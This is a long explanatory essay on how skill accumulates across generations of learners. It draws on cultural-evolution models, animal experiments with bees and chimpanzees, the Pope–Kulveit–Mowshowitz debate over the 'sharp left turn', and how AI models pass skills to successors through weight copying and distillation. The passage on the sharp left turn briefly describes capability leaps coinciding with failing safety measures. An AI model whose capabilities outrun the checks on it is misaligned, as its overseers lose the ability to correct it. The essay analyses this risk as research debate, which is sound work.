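A threshold can arise when discovery builds on what a learner already has. Suppose copying takes no time or effort and each learner adds a fixed proportion g to the skill it inherits. Skill then changes from S to S′ = φ(1 + g)S in each generation, where φ is the fraction that survives copying. With 80% fidelity, a learner that adds 25% only replaces what was lost. Skill grows without limit if each learner adds 30%, and shrinks towards nothing if each adds 20%. A small improvement in copying can therefore turn stagnation into sustained growth.

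Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, found a threshold by simulation. Each simulated group started with two of the ten simple traits it could invent from scratch. At each step, the group invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one, or lost one. Lewis and Laland ran each group for 5,000 steps and repeated this with many different probabilities for the four events.

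Complex culture appeared only when the probability of losing a trait was 0.5 or less, with a little at 0.5 and much more at 0.4. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in how cumulative a group's culture became, while the rate of combining traits explained 30%. The rate of inventing new traits from scratch made no significant difference.

The threshold of 0.5 follows more or less from the model's set-up. The four probabilities add up to one, so a loss rate above 0.5 means that the group loses traits more often than it gains them, and no culture could grow for long under those conditions. The threshold doesn't mean that half the skill must get through, because Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity and left out individual learners altogether. Their other results are more informative. In separate runs where the rates varied independently, loss still mattered most.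 Invention from scratch mattered little, which suggests that a line of learners doesn't need many wholly original ideas, as long as it keeps the old ones long enough to combine them. This counts slightly against the view that AI models will stall because they rarely invent new concepts, although Lewis and Laland's model had no way for a complex trait to appear in one go.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulated brains and learning strategies evolving together and found a stricter threshold. A population that already relied on learning from others could evolve large brains and still more social learning under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 0.85. A population that started out learning mostly alone needed fidelity of nearly 100%, partly because copying had to be beneficial from the start, when there was little worth copying. The researchers also say they made assumptions that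 disfavored social learning.

These numbers measure different things, so they needn't agree, and none of them is a target for AI. But they all show that accumulation can be very sensitive to losses over part of the range. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) argue that how often learners meet, and whether they are flexible enough to give up an old method for a better one, are just as critical to cumulative culture as fidelity.

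Most models also give a learner one period of copying, early in life. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) studied what happens when people can pick up, drop and relearn cultural traits. They asked whether each trait could have a single score, like fitness in biology, that predicts which traits win in the long run. According to the blog post *Cultural and Biological evolution similar, or not?* (2009), such a score works if individuals have many chances to learn, whether from parents, other elders or people their own age, but may be logically impossible if they have few. We therefore can't assume that better methods will replace worse ones in a line of learners who copy only once, though the result doesn't address the total amount of skill.

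### Who decides how long to learn?

In the illustration, learners copy first and then make discoveries for the rest of their lives, whether or not this schedule benefits them. In *On Optimal Learning Schedules and the Marginal Value of Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2013), Lehmann, Wakano and Aoki let natural selection determine the schedule. Their simulated individuals copy an elder in infancy, make discoveries or copy one another as juveniles, and spend adulthood gathering resources, which determine how many offspring they have. More learning makes an adult better at gathering but leaves fewer years for it.

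They found that even instant, perfect copying from elders at most doubles the knowledge individuals would have from discovery alone. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, where perfect, free copying removes the ceiling.

The difference comes from when individuals stop learning. Suppose an adult with A units of knowledge gathers 1 + vA a year, where v is the extra amount gathered per unit of knowledge. In a life of T years, another year of discovery adds d units, which increase gathering in every remaining year, but it takes up a year of gathering. If knowledge doesn't change with time and there is nothing to inherit, the gain and the loss balance at A = dT/2 − 1/(2v). If copying is instant and perfect, individuals have nearly their whole lives left to use what they know, and the balance moves to A = dT − 1/v, exactly twice as much. With a life of 30 years, 0.4 discoveries a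 year and v = 1, copying raises knowledge from 5.5 units to 11, compared with 12 for someone who spent all 30 years on discovery.

Once the stock reaches that level, nobody gains by adding to it, because the next generation will get the benefit without working for it. Copying from people of the same age helps the group even less. As more juveniles copy, fewer make discoveries, until copying yields no more knowledge than discovery would and everyone knows exactly as much as if nobody had copied.

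So this limit is about incentives, and it wouldn't apply to a single AI developer, who can set how long each model spends on discovery and doesn't care whether the model benefits. It might matter more between rival companies if each could easily train on the others' results. Even among animals, the limit depends on the details. Wakano and Miura (2014), in *Trade-off between learning and exploitation*, compared the timetable for learning that evolution would produce with the one that is best for the population. In a model by Maisonneuve, Lehmann and Mullon (2025), teaching evolves along with the timetable for learning, and together they increase how much knowledge accumulates.

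Lehmann and Mesoudi also disagree about how copying works. In Lehmann's model, infants learn faster the more they have left to learn, so absorbing 90% of a large stock of knowledge takes no longer than absorbing 90% of a small one. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* says this assumption is sometimes appropriate but has "no reason to be true in general", and credits Mesoudi with showing that without it, the effort of copying limits how much knowledge a population can hold. In AI, copying a file of weights is much like learning in Lehmann's model, while training new weights on a predecessor's work is probably closer to learning in Mesoudi's.

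### Mortal learners against an immortal one

None of these results compares a line of short-lived learners with a single learner that never dies. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, note that a test of cumulative culture must at least compare a chain of learners with one individual who has the same amount of time. Even that isn't sufficient, because if the chain reaches a solution sooner, the individual might still have reached it eventually.

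Nakata and Takezawa (2023) made such a comparison in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Their learners explored a network of 60 points containing six goals. Rewards increased with a goal's distance from the start, from 1 for the nearest to 36 for the furthest. Learners started by wandering at random and improved through reinforcement learning. The distant goals were hard to find, and in the first round 96% of learners ended up at one of the two nearest.

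Each learner lived for a fixed number of rounds. In some rounds its teacher led it along a path the teacher had found, and in the others it explored alone. After one lesson on the shortest path to the fifth goal, fewer than 6% of learners reached that goal on their next attempt.

With lives of only ten rounds, a learner on its own earned 3.43 on average. Chains with one to three rounds of teaching never did noticeably better, even after thousands of generations. Chains with four or more rounds did, and more teaching improved them further, even though it left less time to explore. But with lives of 5,000 rounds, the best chains spent only 10% of their time on teaching, and those that spent more than 70% did worse than a learner with no teacher. So a short life is a reason to spend a larger share of it copying, at least when the task is too hard to solve within one life.

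The immortal learners explored for as many rounds as all the generations of a chain combined, and never lost anything. They improved much faster than the chains, but chains with enough teaching caught up and then overtook them when each generation lived for 10 or 100 rounds.

This can't happen in the illustration, where persistence without forgetting is the best any line of learners can do. The likely explanation is that the immortals got stuck. Nearly all of the learners exploring alone had reached the fourth goal by their 5,000th round, but few got any further in 40,000 rounds. A student started with only a loose version of its teacher's habits, including its detours, and could still find something better by chance. Slightly unreliable teaching also worked better than the most exact kind, since chains rarely accumulated anything when Nakata and Takezawa had the teachers always show the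 path they rated highest.

It's only one simulation, with a fixed set of goals and a simple learning rule. An immortal learner that deliberately tried new routes might not have got stuck. Still, the result shows that a persistent learner can also keep its bad habits, which the simple equation leaves out.

### How many learners does it take?

So far, unreliable copying has mostly meant losing a share of the stock of skill. But copying errors are also random, and occasionally a student misunderstands the teacher and ends up with something better. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this idea in a model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost a series of valuable skills over about 8,000 years. He thought their population may have been too small to maintain those skills.

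In the model, each of the N learners in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, whose skill is z. *Model 9*, a tutorial on the model, separates two kinds of error. Mistakes in copying always reduce the learner's skill, by an amount α. Experiments, guesses and inferences can raise or lower it, and β measures how widely their results vary. Henrich drew each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill.

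The peak of this curve is at z − α. The average of a Gumbel distribution is εβ above its peak, where ε is about 0.577, so the average learner ends up with z − α + εβ. If copying is hard, that is well below the teacher. But the next generation won't copy the average learner. It will copy the best of N, who on average is another β ln N higher. From one generation to the next, then, skill changes by

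Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens at N = e^(α/β − ε). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to copy relative to how much the results vary. Keeping the skill from declining takes about 83 learners if the ratio is 5 and about 616 if it is 7. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

Skill will rise among unreliable learners even if almost every student is worse than the teacher, provided that enough students try and the next generation can tell which of them did best. A million independent learners could sustain a skill with a ratio of about 14.

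But the learners have to be independent. A million instances running on the same weights count as one copy for this purpose, although their attempts at a task will still vary, which helps with discovery. To get the full benefit of Henrich's effect at the handover, a developer would have to train many different successors and keep the best.

The numbers also depend heavily on how copying errors are distributed. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread, exceptionally good copies would be much rarer, and the population needed would rise from 83 to about 2,000 in the first case and from 616 to about two million in the second. Neither 83 nor 616 is a usable estimate for any real skill.

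Mesoudi changed the model differently, letting copying losses grow in proportion to the skill that learners have to acquire. Skill then levels off at β(ε + ln N)/α. With the values he used (α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and 100 learners), that ceiling is about 1.3. Having 10,000 times as many learners, or a million, would raise it less than threefold, to 3.6.

Henrich's explanation has met strong opposition. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised both his model and a later one by Adam Powell and colleagues, which used a similar idea to explain when and where complex toolkits appeared in the Stone Age. According to Leiden University's summary, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they argued that there are no data showing that modern human behaviour emerged while populations were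 growing, or that population size directly affects the rate of innovation. They also found that the Tasmanian record contradicts the models' predictions.

Their theoretical objection was that population size matters in these models only under implausible conditions. The most important condition is that learners can find the most skilled person and copy them. If children mostly learn from their own parents, a brilliant toolmaker elsewhere on the island makes little difference. Mesoudi's simulations support this, since population size had no effect when learners copied someone at random.

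Henrich and other defenders of the theory reply that a headcount from archaeology is a poor test, because the theory depends on how many people can learn from one another. A large population split into isolated bands might behave like a small one. The defenders can also cite experiments. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, laboratory groups are more likely to build on earlier work when they are larger or partly connected, and when they can use teaching or language, as the models predict.

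The reply defends the mechanism reasonably well, but the historical claim less well. If only the number of connected learners matters, and archaeologists can't measure it, then the Tasmanian case can't do much to confirm the theory either. The experiments show that group size can matter over a few simulated generations, but they don't show that it caused losses over 8,000 years.

The doubtful assumption is easier to satisfy for AI, because a developer can look at the results of every instance and doesn't have to rely on what a learner's parents happened to know. But this helps only if the developer has a good verifier.

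## Did inherited learning cause the human leap in capability?

Simulations can only show how skill might build up over generations. Our own species is the one case where it has clearly done so for thousands of generations, and it shows no sign of stopping. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago and lived by hunting and gathering for almost all of that time. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing about 6,000 years ago.

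Some AI safety researchers read this history as a warning that training might produce something inside an AI model that learns much faster than the training process does. Evolution produced human brains, and humans then gained new abilities far faster than evolution had ever provided them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called such a leap a "sharp left turn". His term also covers safety measures failing at the same time, but only the leap in ability bears on inherited learning.

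Pope (2023) answered in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had one specific cause, which is absent from AI development. His essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and drew long replies.

### A billion lessons lost at each death

Most animals learn throughout their lives. In Pope's account, everything they learned is lost when they die, and the next generation gets only genes, which natural selection has changed very slightly. Humans also learn throughout their lives, but they pass on some of what they know before they die. Pope compares this to distillation in machine learning, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

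Pope estimates the difference this makes by assuming that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, the culture still gains the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope considers this estimate conservative because a brain update is probably also better at accumulating information than an evolutionary one.

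The two kinds of update aren't directly comparable. A round of natural selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, whereas a brain update might record only that a berry was sour. But even if Pope has overvalued brain updates by a factor of 1,000, culture would still change about 100 times as fast as genes.

Pope also implicitly assumes that whatever learning enters the culture stays there, and this assumption matters more. His one part in 10,000 is the share of new learning that enters. If each generation instead kept only one part in 10,000 of everything its predecessors knew, fidelity would be 0.0001, and by the earlier equation for the ceiling, skill would never rise noticeably above what one person can learn in a lifetime. The leap therefore needed a culture that kept old knowledge almost perfectly, even if it absorbed only a tiny share of new knowledge.

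### Why Pope expects no such leap in AI

No sensible developer would recreate the conditions for the human leap, which would mean letting a model learn for billions of steps, deleting it, changing its starting design slightly and beginning again. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run, which they tune beforehand using much smaller ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing.

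Researchers have tried training in two levels, where an outer process adjusts how an inner one learns. Pope cites a method that used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process than in the outer one, which is far below a ratio of a billion. Pope also cites a later study that got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process's computing.

Pope also addresses the objection that developers who train each new model from scratch throw away the computing that went into the old one. He answers that each leading model uses many times as much computing as the one before. If it uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on), so reusing everything perfectly would be a modest gain. If it uses only twice as much, the earlier models together used about as much as the newest one, and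 perfect reuse would double the total, which is still far less than a factor of 100,000.

Pope doesn't conclude that AI progress must be gradual. He describes two ways in which it could speed up sharply:

- AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress bends upwards around the time they contribute more than people do.
- An AI system looks for new training data that will make it more capable. It might, for example, run a very fast cycle of biological experiments to get better at bioengineering.

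The second is close to the scheme in which Opus 9's experience trains Opus 10. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither suddenly puts to use a learner many orders of magnitude faster than what drove progress before. He also doubts that models can get far by refining their own data without running new experiments, since human theorists can't get far without experiments either.

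### Were animals already passing on what they learned?

The researcher Jan Kulveit replied in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's history of animals is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on much more than genes. Parents teach and the young imitate. Conditions in the womb affect offspring, chemical marks on DNA can carry over between generations, and beavers leave their dams behind. Because this sort of inheritance has evolved many times, Kulveit finds it suspicious that an enormous benefit from it would have been available but unused until humans evolved.

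Monkeys, for example, have mirror neurons, which fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. Kulveit regards this as ample for copying a parent's behaviour, though the number of neurons doesn't show how much monkeys learn by watching. Studies of behaviour are better evidence. According to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, minnows learn from one another to recognise predators, and reef fish keep to traditional migration routes. Such traditions can be so stable that they make it harder for animals to adapt when their surroundings change.

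In Kulveit's alternative history, our ancestors could already pass on plenty of what they learned, and some other change caused the leap. Perhaps cultural practices began to spread and compete with one another. That would have started a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one, and this faster search found fire, language and trade. To show the difference from Pope's account, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. Every ancestor can easily pass on 128 bits, but progress leaps only when someone stumbles on the right ones. If human history was like that, AI might also leap when somebody finds the right trick, so it isn't very reassuring that AI developers don't throw away a large amount of learning.

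Pope replied that the animals' channels were roughly saturated. A channel that always carries about the same amount gives every generation the same head start. A young chimpanzee that learns nut-cracking from its mother is better off than one that has to work it out, but its own offspring will also start with only nut-cracking. Such channels raise the level of skill without making it grow faster across generations. Human culture carries more with each generation, so it also changes the rate of growth. Pope added that he hadn't set out to explain why humans were the species that managed this.

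Kulveit didn't accept the word "saturated". Monkeys could probably take in more than their parents pass on, but passing on more may not have been worthwhile. He compared this to old telephone wires, which could carry far more than voice calls but didn't until people attached modems. Language may similarly have let our ancestors use spare capacity to pass on more.

Later work supports the flat line on Pope's graph. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (marks on DNA) and parental effects, and concluded that other species also have cumulative change and accurate transmission. In remarks published by SciTechDaily, Morgan said that the non-human systems accumulate changes and then hit constraints, whereas human culture keeps going. This doesn't settle what the constraints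 are, which Pope and Kulveit disagree about. Some researchers doubt that there is even this much accumulation. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues that animal traditions spread and persist but generally don't improve.

Tests on living people can't easily settle it either. A team led by the psychologist Michael Tomasello gave the same set of tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* in The Conversation reports that the children did better only in social learning. This seems to support Pope, but Kulveit warns that humans have evolved alongside culture for around ten thousand generations, so our talent for social learning may be a result of culture rather than its cause.

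Kulveit also disputed what Pope wrote about AI, arguing that a deployed model such as GPT-4 loses what a user taught it once the chat ends. The objection is fair, because Pope's comparison is about training. A million instances that each learn for a week and then lose everything they learned are much more like Pope's animals than a training run is. How much this loss matters depends on how much of what a model works out in a session is worth keeping, which neither Kulveit nor Pope estimates.

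### Is the human leap still evidence?

Mowshowitz objected on different grounds in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He thinks Pope's two routes to fast progress are very much like culture. AI systems that improve AI research are doing what humans do when they find better ways to train other humans, and systems that gather training data resemble parents and teachers preparing lessons. He sees no reason why these systems couldn't also speed up progress by orders of magnitude. An AI that matched human researchers, worked at machine speed and ran in many copies would seem to do so.

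He also asked readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains. Everyone would then worry less about a sudden leap in AI, so the leap that did happen should make people worry at least slightly more.

Pope answered that this follows only if the human leap would have been less likely without a general tendency towards leaps. If the leap was 99% likely with such a tendency, and 99% likely without it because of the billionfold gap between brains and evolution, it is no evidence either way about whether the tendency exists. He rated the similarity to culture as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering, but considered similarity the wrong test. He thought forecasters should work out the causes in each case and carry over only the shared ones.

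Mowshowitz accepted that a leap that was bound to happen is no evidence of anything further, but pointed out that most people wouldn't have thought the leap obvious beforehand. Pope's case seems weakest to me here, because a figure like 99% requires great confidence in his explanation, and Kulveit gives good reasons for having less. If the chance of a human leap without any general tendency was only 50%, the leap favours the tendency by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

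### What bees and chimpanzees can learn from one another

On the simplest reading of Pope's account, animals should be unable to inherit any skill they couldn't have found on their own. Two teams tested this in studies published on the same day in March 2024.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box with sugar solution under a lid. To turn the lid, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. The researchers gave closed boxes to three colonies that had never seen one opened. Two colonies had the boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and the third for three hours a day over 24 days. No bee opened a box. Most bees would have had less time in the wild, since an earlier study found that a wild bumblebee forages for about eight days on average before it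 dies.

The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took around two days per bee. These bees refused to touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Each of 15 untrained bees then foraged beside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

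Whether a learner succeeded may have depended on how its demonstrator opened the box. Some demonstrators pushed one tab, walked or flew around, and then pushed the other, while others squeezed between the tabs in a single movement. Five of the ten learners paired with a squeezing demonstrator succeeded, and none of the five paired with the other kind did. Learners tended to follow close behind the demonstrator and so made the same movement themselves. With numbers this small the result could be chance, but it suggests that how easily a skill passes on can depend on how the teacher performs it.

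In a short chain, one bee learned the skill from a demonstrator and taught a second, which taught a third. But the researchers gave the first two bees extra training before they taught, so the skill didn't pass down the chain unaided.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, used a kind of vending machine at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push the drawer back to get peanuts. For three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees in two groups managed it. The machines stayed for another eight months, and nobody found a ball inside one.

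The researchers then trained one female in each group in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 others learned. Chimpanzees who had watched more successes tended to learn faster, though Rachel succeeded after seeing only nine, while Maggie saw 289 and never succeeded. The estimated share of learning that came from watching others was imprecise, ranging from 18.5% to 100%. The two phases also differed, because the researchers had moved the machine and handed out the peanuts themselves in the second. Still, after 11 months without a single success, it's hard to believe that 14 chimpanzees would have worked it out alone.

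*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that none of four chimpanzees picked up the technique, despite six different ways of showing it to them.

The two March studies are evidence against the idea that, before humans, no hard-won skill outlived the animal that learned it. They are less of a problem for Pope's answer about saturation, because in both studies people supplied the new skill and the animals only spread it. Neither team saw a learner improve on the skill and pass on the improvement. Van Leeuwen and colleagues doubt that social transmission itself is what limits animals.

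Wild chimpanzees may have gone further and accumulated skill over a few steps. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), by Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, compares foraging methods and genetic links at 35 sites across Africa. In the Congo region, chimpanzees dig down to a termite nest with a strong stick and then fish for termites with a long stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. Distant groups that share such toolsets also tend to share genetic markers of past migration, more so than groups that share simple tools. According to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, one would expect this pattern if chimpanzees rarely invent toolsets and mostly get them from females who move between groups. The evidence is indirect, since sticks rot and nobody observed the toolsets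 develop and spread. Gunasekaram and colleagues attribute the small number of steps to limited contact between groups, which would limit how many teachers a learner meets rather than how much it can learn from each.

### Experiments with people

Researchers can also replace people one at a time in the laboratory and see whether the work improves. In a transmission-chain experiment, each participant sees the previous participant's result or method before trying the task. In related designs, groups work together and copy one another. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that groups faced with a complex task accumulated good solutions more readily than individuals. However, the advantage of larger groups mentioned earlier isn't consistent, and at least one experiment found the opposite. Participants also arrive with language and years of schooling, so these experiments can show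 how culture builds once it exists but not how it began.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review covering animals, humans and machines, explains why partly connected groups tend to do best. If everyone can copy everyone, they soon settle on the same solution and have nothing left to combine. The review also describes a study that recorded 32 medicinal plants used by the BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people in Central Africa. Gorillas use nine of these plants and chimpanzees six. No one BaYaka person knew all 32. Pope's arithmetic leaves out this kind of specialisation because it treats culture as a larger inheritance for each person.

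### Clever animals that inherit almost nothing

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are the best natural example of intelligence without inherited learning. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) describes octopuses that take the lids off jars, pull L-shaped containers out of crevices whatever angle they lie at, and carry coconut shells to hide in later. An octopus has up to 500 million neurons. Yet these animals typically live six months to two years, form no lasting bonds and don't care for their young after they hatch.

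Their intelligence is hard to explain with the usual theory that big brains evolve along with long lives and complicated social groups. Amodio and colleagues suggest that the ancestors of these animals lost their protective shells around 275 million years ago. In this account, predators then killed so many of them that breeding early became more advantageous than living long, while the survivors needed intelligence to hide and find food. Nautiluses, which kept their shells, live up to 20 years. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* also favours environmental over social explanations for their large brains. A short life may even have encouraged fast learning. A simulation in *Need for speed* (Liedtke and Fromhage, 2019) found that short lives can favour better learners, because an animal with little time has to learn quickly to benefit at all.

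The earlier equation suggests that octopuses would not have built a civilisation just by living longer, though people sometimes say they would. With fidelity at zero, each generation ends with only what it discovered itself. An octopus that lived ten times as long might know ten times as much, but its young would still start with nothing. *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* reports that some species in cold or deep water live an estimated seven to ten years, but they too die once their eggs have hatched.

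| Learner | Length of life | Learning from others | Skill built up over generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow-water octopuses | 1–2 years | No known teaching of young | None known |
| Bumblebees | About 8 days of foraging | Yes, in the laboratory | None known |
| Chimpanzees | Over 40 years | Yes | A few toolsets |
| Humans | Decades | Yes, with language | No apparent limit |

Lifespan predicts rather little about how clever a species is or how much skill it accumulates. Octopuses are clever despite short lives, and chimpanzees have decades to learn and teach but have accumulated only a little. Skill builds up only where learners pass it on, so transfer seems necessary. It isn't enough, though, because bees and chimpanzees can both pass on a skill without making the human leap. Long life and transfer probably work together, because a longer life leaves more time to absorb a large stock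 of skills and then add to it. Comparing octopuses, bees, chimpanzees and humans can't prove this, since they also differ in language, hands and brain size.

A complete break between generations does more harm than short lives do. In temperate regions, bumblebee colonies die out each year, and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Even if a colony discovered something difficult, the knowledge would probably be lost by spring.

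Replacing learners can sometimes help. In an experiment cited by Bridges and colleagues, pairs of homing pigeons flew home repeatedly from an unfamiliar place. When the researchers kept swapping one bird for a newcomer, the pairs found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds did, even though each swap removed an experienced flier. A single pigeon could in theory have found the same routes, so the swaps only sped up the search.

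The closest animal parallel to a line of AI models would be a species whose workers die young but whose colony carries on without starting over. Honeybees, stingless bees and some tropical bumblebees live this way, in colonies that last years or even decades. Bridges and colleagues consider them the best insects in which to look for cumulative culture in nature. Honeybees seem to learn part of their dance language from one another, but nobody yet knows whether any colony has built one hard-won skill on another.

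## How does one AI model pass its skills to the next?

Bees and chimpanzees can pass on a skill only by performing it, because the connections in one animal's brain are no use to another. Computers don't have this limit. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this makes them a better form of intelligence than people.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes brain-like computation as "mortal". Such a learner exploits the quirks of its hardware, which saves a lot of energy, but its knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. A younger learner can get that knowledge only by mimicking what the older one does, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". A digital model's weights are a file that works the same way on any suitable computer, so the model survives as long as somebody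 keeps the file.

Digital copies of a model can also learn together. Thousands of copies process different data, each computes how its weights should change, and they all adopt the average change. In a lecture summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing the content of every course.

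In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to share ten bits a second. He told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that copies of a model with a trillion weights share around a trillion bits each time they synchronise, which makes them billions of times better at sharing than people. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the difference at millions of times instead.

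But a trillion bits is the size of the message, which can be much larger than the amount learned. The averaged change can't contain more about the world than the copies' data did. At six bits a word, the figure in Hinton's lecture, 1,000 copies that each read a million words take in at most six billion bits. Someone talking nonstop at ten bits a second would still need 19 years to pass that on, so Hinton's main point holds.

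This kind of sharing happens during training, while the weights can still change. Opus 9's million copies are frozen, so they can leave behind only a record of their work. If Opus 10 has a different design, it can't load Opus 9's weights either, so it is in much the same position as one of Hinton's mortal learners.

### Copying the weights and training on

Copying the old weights and training them further starts with a fidelity of 100%, and the losses come afterwards, through catastrophic forgetting.

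The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured these losses in its 2025 study *On-Policy Distillation*. The researchers wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so they further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on those documents. Before this training, the model answered 18% of questions about the documents correctly, presumably by guessing, and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. After training on the documents alone, it answered 43% of the questions correctly, but its instruction-following score fell to 45%.

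With ordinary chat mixed into the training material, so that documents made up 70% of it, the model scored 36% on the questions and 79% on instructions. No mixture kept the original score. With LoRA, a method that restricts how much training can change a model, the model learned less and still forgot.

They even found that a larger Qwen model got worse when they trained it on its own answers. On average, such answers contain nothing new, but each batch is a slightly unrepresentative sample, so training on it moves the weights slightly away from their starting point. The original model wrote the answers, so they fit the changed model less and less well. A developer therefore can't preserve a skill just by training the model on its own answers.

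A successor could also inherit only part of a network. In *Learngene*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated generations of agents that pass on "learngenes", fragments of the network that hold knowledge not specific to any one task. New agents start with these fragments and adapt to new tasks quickly. It would be much harder to tell which fragments to keep in a large language model, where skills overlap in the same weights.

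### Learning from the predecessor's probabilities

When the design changes, the developer has to transfer the skill without copying the weights. Distillation does this by training one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In a lineage, the teacher is usually the student's predecessor.

A language model doesn't directly produce a word. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one. After "The nurse gave the patient a", the teacher might give 30% to "glass", 20% to "pill", and almost nothing to "carrot". A written text records only the token that came next. In distillation from probabilities, the student sees the whole list, and training reduces this loss:

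L = −Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

Here p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p_S(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but replaces the teacher's probabilities with 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others.

The small probabilities contain useful information about how the teacher generalises. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that an image model is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. When the teacher is very confident, these differences are too small to affect the loss much. Hinton and his colleagues therefore flattened both models' probabilities during training by dividing their raw scores by a number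 called the temperature. If two options have scores of 10 and 0, the second gets a probability of about 0.005% at a temperature of 1 and about 12% at a temperature of 5. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, so it gained about nine-tenths of the large network's advantage.

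The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits, since some 2s look more like a 3 than others do. After the researchers corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

In speech recognition, a network trained on the correct answers for just 3% of the data identified 44.5% of sound frames correctly. When the network instead learned from the probabilities that a model trained on all the data gave for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to that model's 58.9%. A student can therefore nearly catch up with its predecessor using far fewer examples, and the time this takes is one of the limits on accumulation in the earlier equation.

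Hinton and colleagues also distilled ten separately trained speech models into one. The single model kept more than 80% of the improvement gained by combining the ten. Because the ten had started from different random weights, averaging their weights probably wouldn't have worked. If agents learned separate jobs and their weights diverged, as in the "hive mind" proposal, distillation might pool their skills better than Hinton's weight averaging.

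### Learning from the predecessor's written work

Often the predecessor passes on only text. It writes answers, the developer selects some of them, and the successor trains on them as it would on any other text. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this aims at the same result as matching the predecessor's probabilities, because over many samples each token appears about as often as those probabilities dictate. Training on text takes more samples, but the two models can have completely different designs and vocabularies, and people or programs can check the text before training.

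*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example, and involves several handovers:

1. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it maths, coding and logic problems with answers that a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training made the successful attempts more likely. The result was R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human examples of how to reason.
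2. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek gathered thousands of readable worked solutions, including tidied-up outputs from R1-Zero, and used them to start training a second model, R1.
3. R1 went through its own reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.
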